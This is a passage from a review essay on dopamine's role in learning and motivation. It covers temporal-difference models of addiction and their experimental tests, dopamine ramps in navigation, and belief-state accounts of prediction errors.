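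Instant revaluation has limits in behaviour too. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them thirsty with both disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before. Apparently a change in a rat's bodily state can immediately change how attractive a cue is, but the rat may need experience to learn that an action's outcome has become more valuable. Part of the difference may come from the extra steps in Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, where the rat had to press the lever, walk over and open a flap. In the salt experiment, the lever signalled that salt would arrive within eight seconds.

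### Learning first, or performance first

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) is the most thorough recent defence of learning as dopamine's main function. It accepts that dopamine affects movement, but argues that signals lasting less than a second contribute little to what an animal does at that moment and a great deal to what it does later. The question is partly about mechanism, because a burst of dopamine has to change the firing of striatal cells quickly and reversibly to prompt an action, but has to leave a lasting change in their connections to produce learning.

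Much of the earlier evidence for an immediate effect came from stimulating dopamine neurons with light, and the review makes a good case that the stimulation was often too strong. Coddington and Dudman (2018) compared how strongly their light and a natural reward activated the neurons' endings. Stimulation set mice moving only when it was about five times as strong as the natural response, and only in the substantia nigra. At natural strength, it still taught the mice to prefer a place. In 2024 the review's own group recorded striatal cells and found robust rapid changes in firing only when dopamine release exceeded about three to four times the amount a reward produces.

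Timing experiments lead to the same conclusion. Kwang Lee and colleagues (2020) silenced dopamine neurons in mice that had learned to lick in anticipation of a reward. Silencing them just after the reward greatly reduced the licking. Silencing them before the reward, when the mice were starting to lick, had a modest effect in the substantia nigra and no significant effect in the VTA. Silencing a motor area of the cortex produced the reverse pattern. Pan and colleagues (2021) found that dopamine stimulation at natural strength could replace a reward and keep mice responding to a cue, but could not replace the cue, even after many sessions.

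Incentive salience can accommodate Pan's result. Berridge claims that dopamine amplifies the pull of a cue, so a burst without a cue should not create wanting. In the multiplying version of the Zhang model, κ then multiplies zero, and the result is zero. The licking experiment is harder to reconcile with incentive salience, because the cue was present and the mice had learned it. Hennig and colleagues disagree with the review on this point, arguing that phasic dopamine has an immediate effect on conditioned responding.

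*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* raises objections to its own position. Several groups have changed how likely animals were to start a movement by silencing dopamine neurons, a method that carries no risk of overstimulation. Some dopamine neurons may specialise in movement, and experiments that manipulate all of them together could hide this. Drugs or very intense events might also push natural dopamine above the level that a surprise reward produces. The paper discusses incentive salience only briefly. It calls the idea that dopamine plays no part in learning hard to defend, and suggests reading Berridge and Robinson as claiming that dopamine matters for both learning and pursuit.

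That verdict seems right about learning, but the review's argument about movement is narrower than its title suggests, because it applies only to effects within one second. The mice that starved, the mice with excess dopamine and the rats that needed salt all differed from normal animals for hours or longer. Experiments with calibrated dopamine bursts do not test what dopamine does to motivation over such periods.

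Evidence for the review's position on dopamine's effects within the first second has grown. Liu and colleagues, in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* paper from Nicolas Tritsch's laboratory, found that quick changes in striatal dopamine were neither necessary nor sufficient to set the vigour of a forelimb movement that a mouse was already making. This is compatible with an earlier finding by da Silva and colleagues (2018) that brief dopamine activity influenced how vigorously mice *started* to move but not how they carried on.

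The review also cites Cai and colleagues (2024), who disabled the machinery that releases dopamine when a dopamine neuron fires. Fast dopamine signals almost disappeared, a background level remained, and the mice moved normally. The review takes this as support for its view, which is fair as far as movement goes. But the mice also learned to tell a rewarded odour from an unrewarded one and to prefer a place where they had been rewarded, though they lacked vigour in acting on what they had learned. On these tasks, losing fast dopamine reduced their motivation more than their learning. Their anticipatory licking for uncertain rewards was also impaired, which could be a failure of motivation or of learning. The mice without bursts in Zweifel's experiment, by contrast, had learned poorly on many tasks. Cai's mice are closer to the ones Berridge described, since they knew where the reward was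 but put less effort into getting it.

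## Drug addiction as a test of the temporal-difference model

Addictive drugs raise dopamine in ordinary animals and people, so they can test the textbook account without mutant mice. Cocaine blocks the dopamine transporter, which Peciña's mice mostly lacked. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine, while nicotine and heroin increase it indirectly by acting on other receptors. If dopamine is the prediction error, each dose should produce a positive error even when the animal fully expects the drug. The animal should therefore keep learning about cocaine indefinitely, whereas it stops learning about food once its prediction matches the food.

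David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, worked out the consequences in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, credit the paper with shaping how the field thinks about addiction. Redish also made predictions specific enough to test, and several have failed.

### An error with a floor

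Redish changed the temporal-difference error to this:

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(new)] − V(old) + D, D}

R is the drug's ordinary reward, d is the time the animal spent in the old state, and D is the extra dopamine the drug produces chemically. The error is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, the usual error plus D or D alone, so it can never fall below D.

Everything distinctive about the model comes from that floor, which prevents learning from ever cancelling the error. Without it, the error would reach zero once the value of the old state had grown to include D, and the drug would act as a larger reward. Usypchuk and colleagues tested that hypothesis when they asked whether light adds to the value of food.

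Suppose a drug is worth 1 as an ordinary reward, D is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The first dose gives an error of 1.5 and raises the value of the state before it from 0 to 0.15. The gains shrink over the next ten doses, as they would for food. Once the value passes 1, the error stays at its floor of 0.5, so every further dose adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Rewards received | Value, food worth 1 | Value, drug as a richer reward (no floor) | Value, drug with Redish's floor |
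|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

Redish's own simulations used a much smaller D of 0.025, with a reward of 1. Early on, the simulated agent takes the drug because it is rewarding, and over hundreds of doses the small D makes its drug use compulsive. The agent becomes addicted although its sensitivity to dopamine never changes.

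Redish writes that the equation reduces to the ordinary one when D is zero, but as printed it does not. With D at zero, it replaces every negative error with zero, so it would also eliminate negative errors about food. The model therefore has to keep the ordinary equation for everything except drugs.

### What the model predicts

Even as the drug's value grows, an addict can still choose something else. The simulated agent's choices depended on how much of the drug it had already taken and on the size of the alternative reward. This fits experiments in which animals choose between cocaine and food, and people between cocaine and money. It may explain why treatment programmes that pay patients to abstain have some success. Redish expected such payments to work best early, before the drug's value had grown.

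Sensitivity to price should decline for the same reason. A cost of 0.5 is half the value of a reward worth 1, but only about 9 per cent of the value of the drug after 100 doses in the table. As the cost rose in the simulations, consumption of natural rewards fell with a slope of −1.5, and consumption of the drug with a slope of −0.8. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which users weigh present against future benefits and drugs become more valuable with use. Redish reads their theory as making drug use about as sensitive to price as other consumption, whereas in his own it becomes less sensitive with experience.

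Real drug use is less sensitive to price than many other kinds of consumption, but so is the use of oxygen, as Redish (2021) points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*. He also notes that addicts' demand curves keep the usual shape: consumption holds up over a range of low prices and then drops steeply, though the drop starts at a higher price than for other users. Any theory in which addicts value drugs highly would predict this, so it does little to support the floor in particular.

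The model also predicts that in an experienced user, dopamine should rise at a cue for the drug, as it does for food, and again when the drug arrives. Phillips and colleagues had found both rises in 2003, in the nucleus accumbens of rats trained to associate a light and sound with cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, calls the tests in humans more equivocal. Even the rat result is weak evidence for the model, because cocaine raises dopamine whatever dopamine signals to the rest of the brain.

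The most useful prediction is that blocking should not occur with cocaine. Blocking depends on the error falling to zero, but with cocaine the error is never below D, so a new cue presented alongside an old one should still gain value.

### Rats learn about cocaine in the ordinary way

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether blocking occurs with cocaine in rats. They paired one cue with cocaine, then added a second cue. These rats learned less about the second cue than rats for which the first cue had not already predicted cocaine. Blocking therefore occurs with cocaine, which contradicts the prediction that it would not.

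How much this counts against the model depends on the size of D. With the D of 0.5 in the table, a new cue would still gain value from an error of 0.5, a third of the error on a rat's first dose. With the D of 0.025 used in the simulations, the error would be about a fortieth of the first-dose error, and the slight learning it caused over a short phase of training could be mistaken for blocking. Panlilio's result is therefore strong evidence against a large uncancellable surge, but it could be compatible with a tiny one that matters only after thousands of doses.

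Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, avoided this difficulty. They trained rats to press two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then greatly reduced the dose on one of them. Under the ordinary rule, a smaller dose than expected gives a negative error, and the lever loses value. Under Redish's rule, the error stays positive however small D is, so the lever should keep gaining value. In later choice tests, the rats' preference for the lever with the reduced dose dropped.

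Preference between levers is relative, so a lever can become less preferred while its value rises, provided the other lever's value rises faster. This is the only way the model can explain the drop in preference, and it would require the rats to have kept earning enough large doses from the other lever. The ordinary rule explains the drop without this condition, and it also explains the blocking result.

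Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that blocking was absent in the rats that responded most for nicotine but present in others. The model could describe only individuals prone to addiction, or these rats could have learned less about the first cue or paid more attention to everything that came with the drug. Redish's equation has no term for differences between individuals, an omission he acknowledges.

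### Dopamine falls as drug use rises

If a drug's value keeps growing, the dopamine response to its cues should grow too, and the response to the drug should at least persist. In 2014, Willuhn, Phillips and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats whose cocaine intake escalated over weeks of long daily access. Phasic dopamine fell in both the ventral and dorsolateral striatum as the rats took more. The rats with the biggest drop in the ventral striatum escalated fastest.

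Willuhn and colleagues then gave the rats L-DOPA at a dose that restored the ventral dopamine signal, and the escalation in drug-taking reversed. This result is hard to fit into Redish's 2004 model, even with adjustments. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values grow without limit, and he proposed a multiplier on R and D that shrinks by 1 per cent with every dose. With D at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the floor on the error then adds at most 5 to the drug's value, however long the habit lasts. The multiplier also shrinks the dopamine signal to about 37 per cent of its starting size after 100 doses. But in that version more dopamine still means a larger error and more drug-taking, whereas restoring dopamine in the rats reduced their drug-taking.

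A simpler explanation is that the rats took cocaine to reach a certain level of dopamine, and needed more cocaine as each dose raised dopamine less. Similarly, Volkow et al. (2019), in *The Neuroscience of Drug Reward and Addiction*, report that the drug produces a smaller rise in dopamine in addicted people, and suggest that they may take it to make up for the gap between the reward they expect from cues and the reward they get. This gap is a negative prediction error. Under the ordinary temporal-difference rule, it should lower the value of the cues until the gap closes, so their explanation needs a reason why the expectation doesn't fall.

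Past drug use may also change the dopamine cells themselves. NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes recordings from rats that had earlier taken cocaine. Their dopamine neurons failed to pause when an expected reward did not arrive, and responded weakly and with poor timing to unexpected rewards. The rats had gone at least a month without the drug, so the effects were lasting. In the temporal-difference model, a missing reward cannot lower a learned value without these pauses. Redish's equation has the same effect on the value of food when D is zero, but in these rats the damage comes from past drug use and affects both positive and negative errors.

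Brain imaging by Anna Konova and colleagues, published in 2023, found a dampened prediction error signal in cocaine users, according to Rutgers University's *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding*. Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* places the deficit in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex and attributes it to a weaker response to the reward received, with the coding of expected reward intact. This kind of imaging does not measure dopamine directly, and comparing users with non-users cannot show whether the weak signal came before or after the cocaine use.

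Neither study repeats the blocking test, and there seems to have been no decisive test of the 2004 model since. In 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa still described the idea that addiction comes from unbounded prediction errors as extensively debated.

### Repairs and rivals

Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, keep Redish's surge, D, but measure every reward against a baseline that rises with long drug use. In simplified form, they subtract this baseline, b, from the error. Once b equals D, an expected dose produces no error, the drug's value stops growing, and blocking returns. The higher baseline also lowers the learned value of ordinary rewards. With b at 0.5, food worth 1 supports a learned value of only 0.5, which resembles the weak response to received rewards in Konova's cocaine users.

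The baseline also explains why long-term users become impulsive. This type of model subtracts the baseline from a delayed reward's value for each step of waiting. In a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, a baseline of 0.1 makes the delayed reward worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so waiting is better. A baseline of 0.3 makes it worth only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the immediate reward is better. However, in the simplified version of the model, blocking should be weakest in animals with little exposure and strongest after long use. Jaffe's nicotine result, in which blocking was absent in the rats that responded most, is hard to reconcile with that, though it concerns a different drug.

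Neither model explains why people keep taking a drug they sincerely want to give up. Keramati and Gutkin offer an explanation in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (2012) and a fuller 2013 paper. They divide decisions into levels, from abstract plans in the ventral striatum down to habits in the dorsal striatum. Each lower level computes its error using the value that the level above assigns to what comes next, and the drug adds a bonus as this value passes down.

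Suppose a smoker's highest level values a cigarette at −1, and the drug adds 0.5 to the error at each level below. The values at the next three levels down settle at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The habit system then favours smoking while the smoker truthfully calls it a mistake. Every value is finite, so expected doses stop producing errors and blocking should occur. However, the model now needs several errors, which differ from level to level, instead of one. Willuhn's results are awkward for this model too, since phasic dopamine also fell in the dorsolateral striatum, where habits should have been taking over.

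Terry Robinson and Berridge (1993) proposed an explanation of addiction that doesn't depend on a faulty learning signal. They argued that repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system, so that it responds more strongly than before, and that learning directs the extra response to taking the drug and to its cues. Wanting can then grow while pleasure fades, and can persist despite the loss of a job, home or family. In the Zhang model, sensitisation raises κ, which immediately makes drug cues more attractive. The learned reward still follows the ordinary rule, so rats should show blocking with cocaine and notice when a dose shrinks, as they did in experiments.

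Redish did not see Robinson and Berridge's theory as a rival, since he identified incentive salience with the value of a state that an action can reach. In his model, though, dopamine is needed to acquire the wanting but is not itself the wanting signal. The fall in dopamine is evidence against Robinson and Berridge, because a sensitised system should respond more strongly with use, whereas Willuhn's rats and Volkow's patients showed weaker responses. Defenders of their theory can reply that a weak response to the drug is compatible with a strong response to its cues, and that sensitisation might emerge only after daily drug-taking stops. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test while people are becoming addicted.

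All the models built on a chemical surge also fail to explain addiction without drugs. As *Disordered gambling* observes, the 2004 model implies that only drugs are addictive, yet gamblers become addicted without taking any. Redish has since moved to a broader view, in which addiction covers many failures of decision-making, including a hijacked error signal.

### Which claims the drug evidence damages

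The 2004 prediction assumed that dopamine is the prediction error and that the brain cannot learn to cancel the dopamine a drug produces. The prediction's failure in blocking tests doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The second is easier to give up, because cocaine slows the clearance of dopamine over minutes, whereas Usypchuk's light produced a strong burst timed to the food. If the drug only partly overrides the cells' own calculation, then under Usypchuk's equation for weaker stimulation, rats can learn to expect the drug's dopamine, and blocking occurs after all.

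That rescue weakens the case for the second claim, that dopamine signals an error and not a level of value. In the blocking and dose experiments, cocaine behaved like a reward that rats can come to expect, so the drug evidence no longer supports the claim in the way Redish hoped it would. The L-DOPA result is a bigger problem for the fifth claim, that dopamine affects behaviour by teaching. Restoring dopamine reduced drug-taking, as though the rats had been taking the drug to keep dopamine at a certain level. If dopamine acted as a teaching signal at the moment of the dose, restoring it should have increased drug-taking.

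The claim that dopamine sends one signal everywhere is weakened only if Keramati and Gutkin are right about the hierarchy, and the evidence for their model is mostly that it fits the conflict addicts describe. The drug experiments do not test whether dopamine signals only value, or whether the brain predicts forward from each state. They varied the amount of drug and the cues that came with it, and testing either claim would require varying something else.

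## Dopamine ramps and the appeal to hidden states

In 2013, a study of rats running through mazes directly challenged the claim that dopamine signals a prediction error rather than the level of value. The rats' dopamine climbed all the way to the goal, but the textbook account predicted that it would stay flat. Defenders of that account replied that the error depends on what situation the animal believes it is in, which nobody can observe directly, and that a prediction error can climb under the right assumptions about that belief. This reply has led to some of the best experiments in the field, but also to the worry that it could explain any result.

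### Dopamine that climbs towards a reward

*Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (Howe, Tierney and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which nine rats learned to run along a T-shaped maze for chocolate milk, turning left or right depending on a tone. A carbon-fibre probe in the striatum measured dopamine ten times a second. The researchers mostly found a gradual rise, or ramp, that lasted for the whole run, rather than separate bursts at the start and the goal. Ramps appeared in 75 per cent of sessions in the lower inner part of the striatum and in 42 per cent in the outer dorsal striatum.

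A dopamine ramp could reflect elapsed time, the sum of bursts at successive landmarks, or nearness to the goal. If it reflected elapsed time, dopamine would be higher at the end of a slow run, while if it were a sum of bursts that partly fade, dopamine would be lower. Across 2,273 runs with a ramp, the peak did not correlate with run duration. If a rat stopped on the way, dopamine held steady or dipped slightly. In a maze with longer arms, the ramp stretched to cover the extra distance and reached nearly the same height. When one goal held more milk, the ramp towards it was larger, and when the researchers swapped the amounts, the larger ramp switched to the other goal, sometimes within a few runs.

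Howe and colleagues concluded that dopamine tracks how close a reward is, weighted by its relative value. That is nearly the definition of a state's value. They also found that dopamine fell on the way to the goal in 22 per cent of recordings from the outer dorsal striatum, which fits poorly with the claim that dopamine sends the same signal everywhere.

In 2016 Arif Hamid, Joshua Berke and colleagues investigated what such a signal might be for. Their rats started each trial by poking their noses into a lit port, waited for a sound, and then chose a port on the left or right. Each side delivered a sugar pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the probabilities changed without warning. The rats started a trial sooner when recent trials had been rewarded more often. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine tracked the rate of reward from minute to minute more closely than did any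 of the 18 other chemicals the researchers measured. Within a trial, dopamine rose in steps as the pellet got nearer. In all six rats with second-by-second recordings, it correlated better with the value in a temporal-difference model than with the model's prediction error.

Value and error are hard to tell apart here because an error occurs exactly when value jumps. The probe's readings also drift over minutes, so researchers usually subtract the level just before each trial, which can make a value signal look like an error signal. Suppose dopamine signals value and a reward always raises it to the same level. The less the rat expected, the lower dopamine started and the larger the rise looks.

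Hamid and colleagues therefore compared pairs of rewarded trials that came within 30 seconds of each other, too close together for much drift. If dopamine signals the error, its peak should be lower on the second trial, because the rat now expects more. If it signals value, the peak should stay the same and the starting level should rise. The peak stayed the same. When the first reward had been relatively unexpected, the starting level rose by about a tenth of an average reward response. That shift is small, but it is in the direction expected if dopamine signals value.

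They then stimulated the dopamine cells with light. When the start port lit up, half a second of stimulation made rats that were not already waiting there begin sooner, cutting the median delay from 2.64 seconds to 2.16. It did not affect which side they chose on the next trial. The same stimulation at the side port made a rat more likely to repeat its choice, whether or not a pellet came. Hamid and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals value throughout, that its level motivates the animal, and that abrupt changes in the level drive learning.

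The same laboratory then looked for this signal in the dopamine cells. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, recorded 27 identified dopamine cells in the part of the VTA that supplies dopamine to the accumbens core, and measured dopamine release in the accumbens during the same task. Firing and release both jumped at the cues. But release also rose as the rats approached a port, and was higher early in a trial if recent trials had been rewarded. Firing showed neither effect. Release depended on recent rewards even while a rat held still with its nose in the port, so movement cannot be the whole explanation.

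Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts of firing carry the prediction error used for learning, while local mechanisms in the accumbens adjust dopamine release to motivate the animal. Other cells and chemicals near a dopamine neuron's endings can change how much it releases without changing how it fires. If Mohebi and colleagues are right, the recordings of firing that made the error account well known did not capture all of the dopamine signal that reaches the striatum. They acknowledge that cells they did not record could have supplied the value signal, although their tracing experiments make it likely that their sample included cells that project to the accumbens core.

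### How an error can climb

In the textbook account, value also rises as an animal approaches a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value of a state n steps from a reward of 1 is 0.9ⁿ. Moving one step closer gives a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.9ⁿ = 0. The rise in value at each step is exactly what discounting predicts, so dopamine stays flat.

Now suppose the animal's estimate of value falls off more steeply with distance, as 0.8ⁿ, while the discount factor is still 0.9. The error on moving from n steps away to n − 1 is:

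δ = 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.8ⁿ = 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The prediction error is 0.013 with ten steps left, 0.041 with five left and 0.1 on the last step. Dopamine would ramp up, and every point on the ramp would be a true temporal-difference error, because each step turns out slightly better than the animal expected.

But learning should push the values up towards 0.9ⁿ on each run and flatten the ramp. Anyone who explains ramps as prediction errors has to say what prevents this.

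*Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* (2014), a note by Samuel Gershman, attributes the ramps to how the brain represents distance. If the animal's value estimate has to be a multiple of its squared proximity to the reward, the values on a ten-step track might be 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 1. Ignoring discounting, the errors are then 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and so on, which rise in a straight line. Learning can multiply all the values by the same number, but it cannot change the shape of the curve, so it never removes the error.

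Ayaka Kato and Kenji Morita suggested in 2016 that values fade between runs. In a simple version, each value gains αδ on every run and loses a fixed fraction of itself. Learning settles when the gain and loss are equal. With a learning rate of 0.4 and a loss of 5 per cent, the values settle at exactly 0.8ⁿ. This fading would therefore sustain the ramp in the example indefinitely.

*Tamping Ramping*, by Kevin Lloyd and Peter Dayan (2015), offers several other explanations of ramps. In one, the animal enters a new internal state when it decides to act, and dopamine rises because acting has a higher value than waiting. If the decision comes at a different moment on each trial, the average over many trials would look like a gradual rise. This probably does not explain the maze results, since Howe and colleagues saw ramps on single runs. Lloyd and Dayan also consider whether dopamine directly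 influences the decision by controlling how strongly the evidence for an action builds up.

### Teleporting mice

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, found a way to separate value from prediction error without having to know why the ramp persists. They put mice in a virtual corridor with a reward at the end, and on some trials they abruptly moved the mouse closer to the reward or changed the speed of travel.

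This works because the mouse ends up five steps from the reward in every row of the table, so a signal of value would be the same each time.

| What happens | Value on arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step, from 6 steps away | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Double speed, from 7 steps away | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Teleport, from 10 steps away | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Standing still, 5 steps away | 0.33 | −0.03 |

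A value signal would also jump after a teleport, but only to the level for the new location, and then continue up the usual ramp. An error signal should briefly rise above the ramp and then fall back. In Kim's mice, teleports produced brief peaks on top of the ramp. The peaks were larger for longer jumps, and for jumps of the same length that ended nearer the reward. Faster travel produced steeper ramps. Kim and colleagues concluded that dopamine follows moment-by-moment changes in value. They also found ramps at every stage they examined, including cell firing, in contrast to the findings of Mohebi and colleagues.

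This is strong evidence that ramps are errors in a virtual corridor, but it does not fully account for the maze data. Howe's rats showed no relation between the peak of the ramp and running speed. However, rats in a maze choose their own speed and may run faster when they expect more reward, so comparing fast and slow runs isolates the effect of speed less well than in Kim's corridor. The pauses remain difficult for the error account, because dopamine stayed up or dipped only slightly when the rats stopped, whereas an error would have dropped to zero or below.

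*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* (2022) supports Kim's reading with another virtual navigation task. A reinforcement learning model based on prediction errors reproduced both the bursts and the ramps, and correctly predicted that performance would improve after a ramp. De Jong, Liang and Lammel (2025) still argue instead that ramps encode value, in the conference poster *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*.

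### Belief states

All these calculations assume that the animal knows which state it is in, but often it cannot. A mouse waiting for water after a cue may not know whether this is a trial on which no water comes. Because the state is hidden, the best the animal can do is keep a probability for each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state.

An animal could keep its belief state up to date as follows. It starts with a probability for each possible situation, based on experience. As time passes, it allows for the chance that the situation has changed by itself. It then multiplies each probability by how likely that situation was to produce what it has just seen or heard, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

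b(new s) ∝ P(observation | new s) × Σ P(new s | old s) b(old s)

where b is the probability the animal assigns to a state and the sum runs over all the old states. The value of the moment is then the average of the states' learned values, weighted by belief:

V = Σ b(s) w(s)

The temporal-difference error δ is calculated from these averages in the usual way. Each learned value w(s) changes by αδb(s), so the error changes a state's value more when the animal thinks that state is more likely.

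Clara Starkweather, Uchida, Gershman and Benedicte Babayan tested this in mice in 2017. An odour signalled a reward that arrived after a delay that varied between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds. In one version of the task the reward always came, and in the other it came on 90 per cent of trials. This difference reversed the way the dopamine response to the reward depended on the delay.

In a simplified version, the reward comes after one, two or three seconds, equally often, and the discount factor is 0.95 per second. If the reward is certain, value rises as the mouse waits because the reward is getting closer, and a late reward is less surprising than an early one. If 10 per cent of trials have no reward, each second without one is also evidence that this is one of those trials. One second without reward rules out a third of the rewarded trials, leaving a probability of 0.6 for "reward still coming"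 and 0.1 for "no reward", so the belief that it is coming falls from 0.90 to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. After two seconds it falls to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

| Reward arrives after | Error if reward is certain | Belief just before, if 90 per cent | Error if 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 2 seconds | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 3 seconds | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The recordings had the same pattern. Dopamine cells responded less to later rewards when the reward was certain, but more to later rewards when it was 90 per cent likely. A clock that starts at the odour and keeps running whether or not the reward has come cannot produce this pattern. In the example, it would give the same error at every delay.

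However, the result is weaker evidence for belief states than it appears. A learner with a clock that stops when the reward arrives would learn exactly the values in the table, because the state "two seconds and nothing yet" contains the relevant information. The reversal is good evidence that the cells' expectations take into account that the reward has not yet arrived, but the brain could produce it without keeping explicit probabilities.

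Two later experiments strengthen the case. In 2018 Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in mice. This changed dopamine responses in the task where reward came on 90 per cent of trials, but not in the task where reward was certain. The result suggests that the cortex supplied the inference and that the mice needed it only when the state of the task was hidden.

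The same year, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman trained mice on blocks of trials of two kinds, one in which an odour was followed by small rewards and one in which the same odour was followed by large rewards. Once the mice were familiar with both, the researchers occasionally gave a block of intermediate rewards. Suppose the small reward is 1 and the large one 10. A mouse that learns each block's reward from scratch should respond more to bigger rewards throughout. A mouse that believes there are only two kinds of block should take a 4 to mean a small block and expect about 1 next time, so a second 4 gives an error of +3. It should take a 6 to mean a large block and expect about 10, so a second 6 gives an error of −4. It should therefore respond less to the second 6 than to the second 4.

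These figures assume the mouse is certain which block it is in, and real beliefs would be less extreme. Even so, dopamine responses rose, fell and rose again as the rewards got bigger, which is the pattern belief-state models predict. This result would be hard to explain with a clock of any kind, because only the size of a reward changed. The size of the dopamine responses also predicted how the mice's behaviour changed afterwards. Defenders of the textbook account have since used belief states to explain experiments in which unannounced free rewards weaken a cue.

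### Networks that find the states themselves

The belief-state calculation requires the animal to know the possible states and the probabilities that connect them. In the models, the modeller supplies both. In 2023 Jay Hennig, Gershman, Uchida and others asked whether a learner could do without this information. They trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back on one another and so carry a memory of earlier inputs, to predict value from the observations alone. The only teaching signal was the temporal-difference error.

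The networks produced errors that resembled the dopamine recordings in tasks of this kind. The researchers could read the correct belief state from a network's internal activity, but only if the network had enough units.

This makes belief states less arbitrary, since a system that learns to predict reward from a history of events will tend to develop something like them. The theory also no longer requires that an animal calculate probabilities, or that the states be ones an experimenter would list. However, the method that trains such networks adjusts each connection using information from many steps later, and it is doubtful that a brain could do that.

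### Why ramps persist, or do not

Uncertainty about hidden states may also explain ramps. In 2022 John Mikhael, Gershman, Uchida and colleagues considered an animal that is never quite sure how far it is from the goal, so its estimate of value is an average over nearby positions. Seeing its surroundings sharpens the estimate for the place the animal has reached, but the estimate for the place ahead stays blurred. Because the prediction error compares these two estimates, learning without a correction for the difference in blur would settle on the wrong values. They argued that a brain that makes this correction will still have a ramp of prediction errors once learning settles.

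They tested the idea by gradually darkening a virtual corridor as mice approached the reward. Dopamine on these trials rose faster than usual at first and then fell below the usual level, making a bump instead of a ramp. The theory also explains why ramps are common when animals move through space and uncommon when they wait after a cue without seeing how close the reward is.

*Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, a 2026 eLife preprint, has a different explanation. It assumes that the brain has two estimates of value. One is the cached value that temporal-difference learning builds up slowly in the striatum. The other is an inferred value, which the animal works out from knowledge of where the goal is, perhaps in frontal cortex. The best use of the inferred value is to train the cached one, so it belongs in the target of the update and not in the prediction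 that the update corrects:

δ = r + γ[kV_inferred(new) + (1 − k)V_cached(new)] − V_cached(old)

Here k, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to inference, and the simulations fix it at 0.5.

Early in training the inferred values are already correct, say 0.9ⁿ with n steps left, while the cached values are still zero. The error is then 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which rises from 0.17 with ten steps left to 0.45 on the last step. When the cached values are halfway to the correct ones, the errors are half as large, and when the cached values are correct, the ramp is gone. So ramps should fade, but much more slowly than the animal's behaviour improves, because the animal can find its way by inference long before the cached values are correct.

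The preprint's simulations reproduce several puzzling findings. Guru and colleagues (2020) saw ramps appear within a few trials in a new environment, shrink with long training, and return when the researchers swapped a large and a small reward. Krausz and colleagues (2023) found that a reward at a goal enlarged the ramp on the next visit even if the rat took another route. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has trouble explaining this because it changes only the values of places the animal has passed through. Mohebi and colleagues (2019) made a similar point, arguing that ramps in their rats changed too quickly from trial to trial for a distorted map of states to explain them.

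The referees liked the idea but found gaps in the case for it. They pointed out that standard temporal-difference learning already reproduces Kim's teleportation results, so fitting them doesn't favor the new model. One referee noted that the simulation of Krausz's maze uses a learning rate of 0.1 for inferred values, while the other simulations use 0.5, and that this difference is not explained. Another doubted that the model can explain why ramps appear in navigation but not usually in conditioning. The preprint's explanation is that simple conditioning provides no sense of distance from which to infer a value, but this is still an assumption.

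The central prediction is that ramps fade in a stable environment, but the evidence is mixed. Guru's results in mice fit this prediction, as does *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (2016), which found no prolonged dopamine signal once rats performed a sequence of actions in a stereotyped way. But Howe and colleagues found that ramps did not shrink as rats got better at the maze, and *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* (2023) reports ramps that stayed stable over 14 days of training. In the 2022 virtual navigation study, the ramp became steeper with learning. The dual-process model can accommodate a slow decline, since a learning rate of 0.01 allows ramps to persist for hundreds of trials, but this makes the prediction hard to test in an ordinary experiment.

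The length of the gap between trials may also explain some of the disagreement. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps in mice only when this gap was short compared with the trials. None of the models above treats the gap as a main factor. The explanation based on fading values seems to predict the opposite result, since a longer gap leaves more time to forget and should produce a larger ramp.

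### Whether the theory can fail

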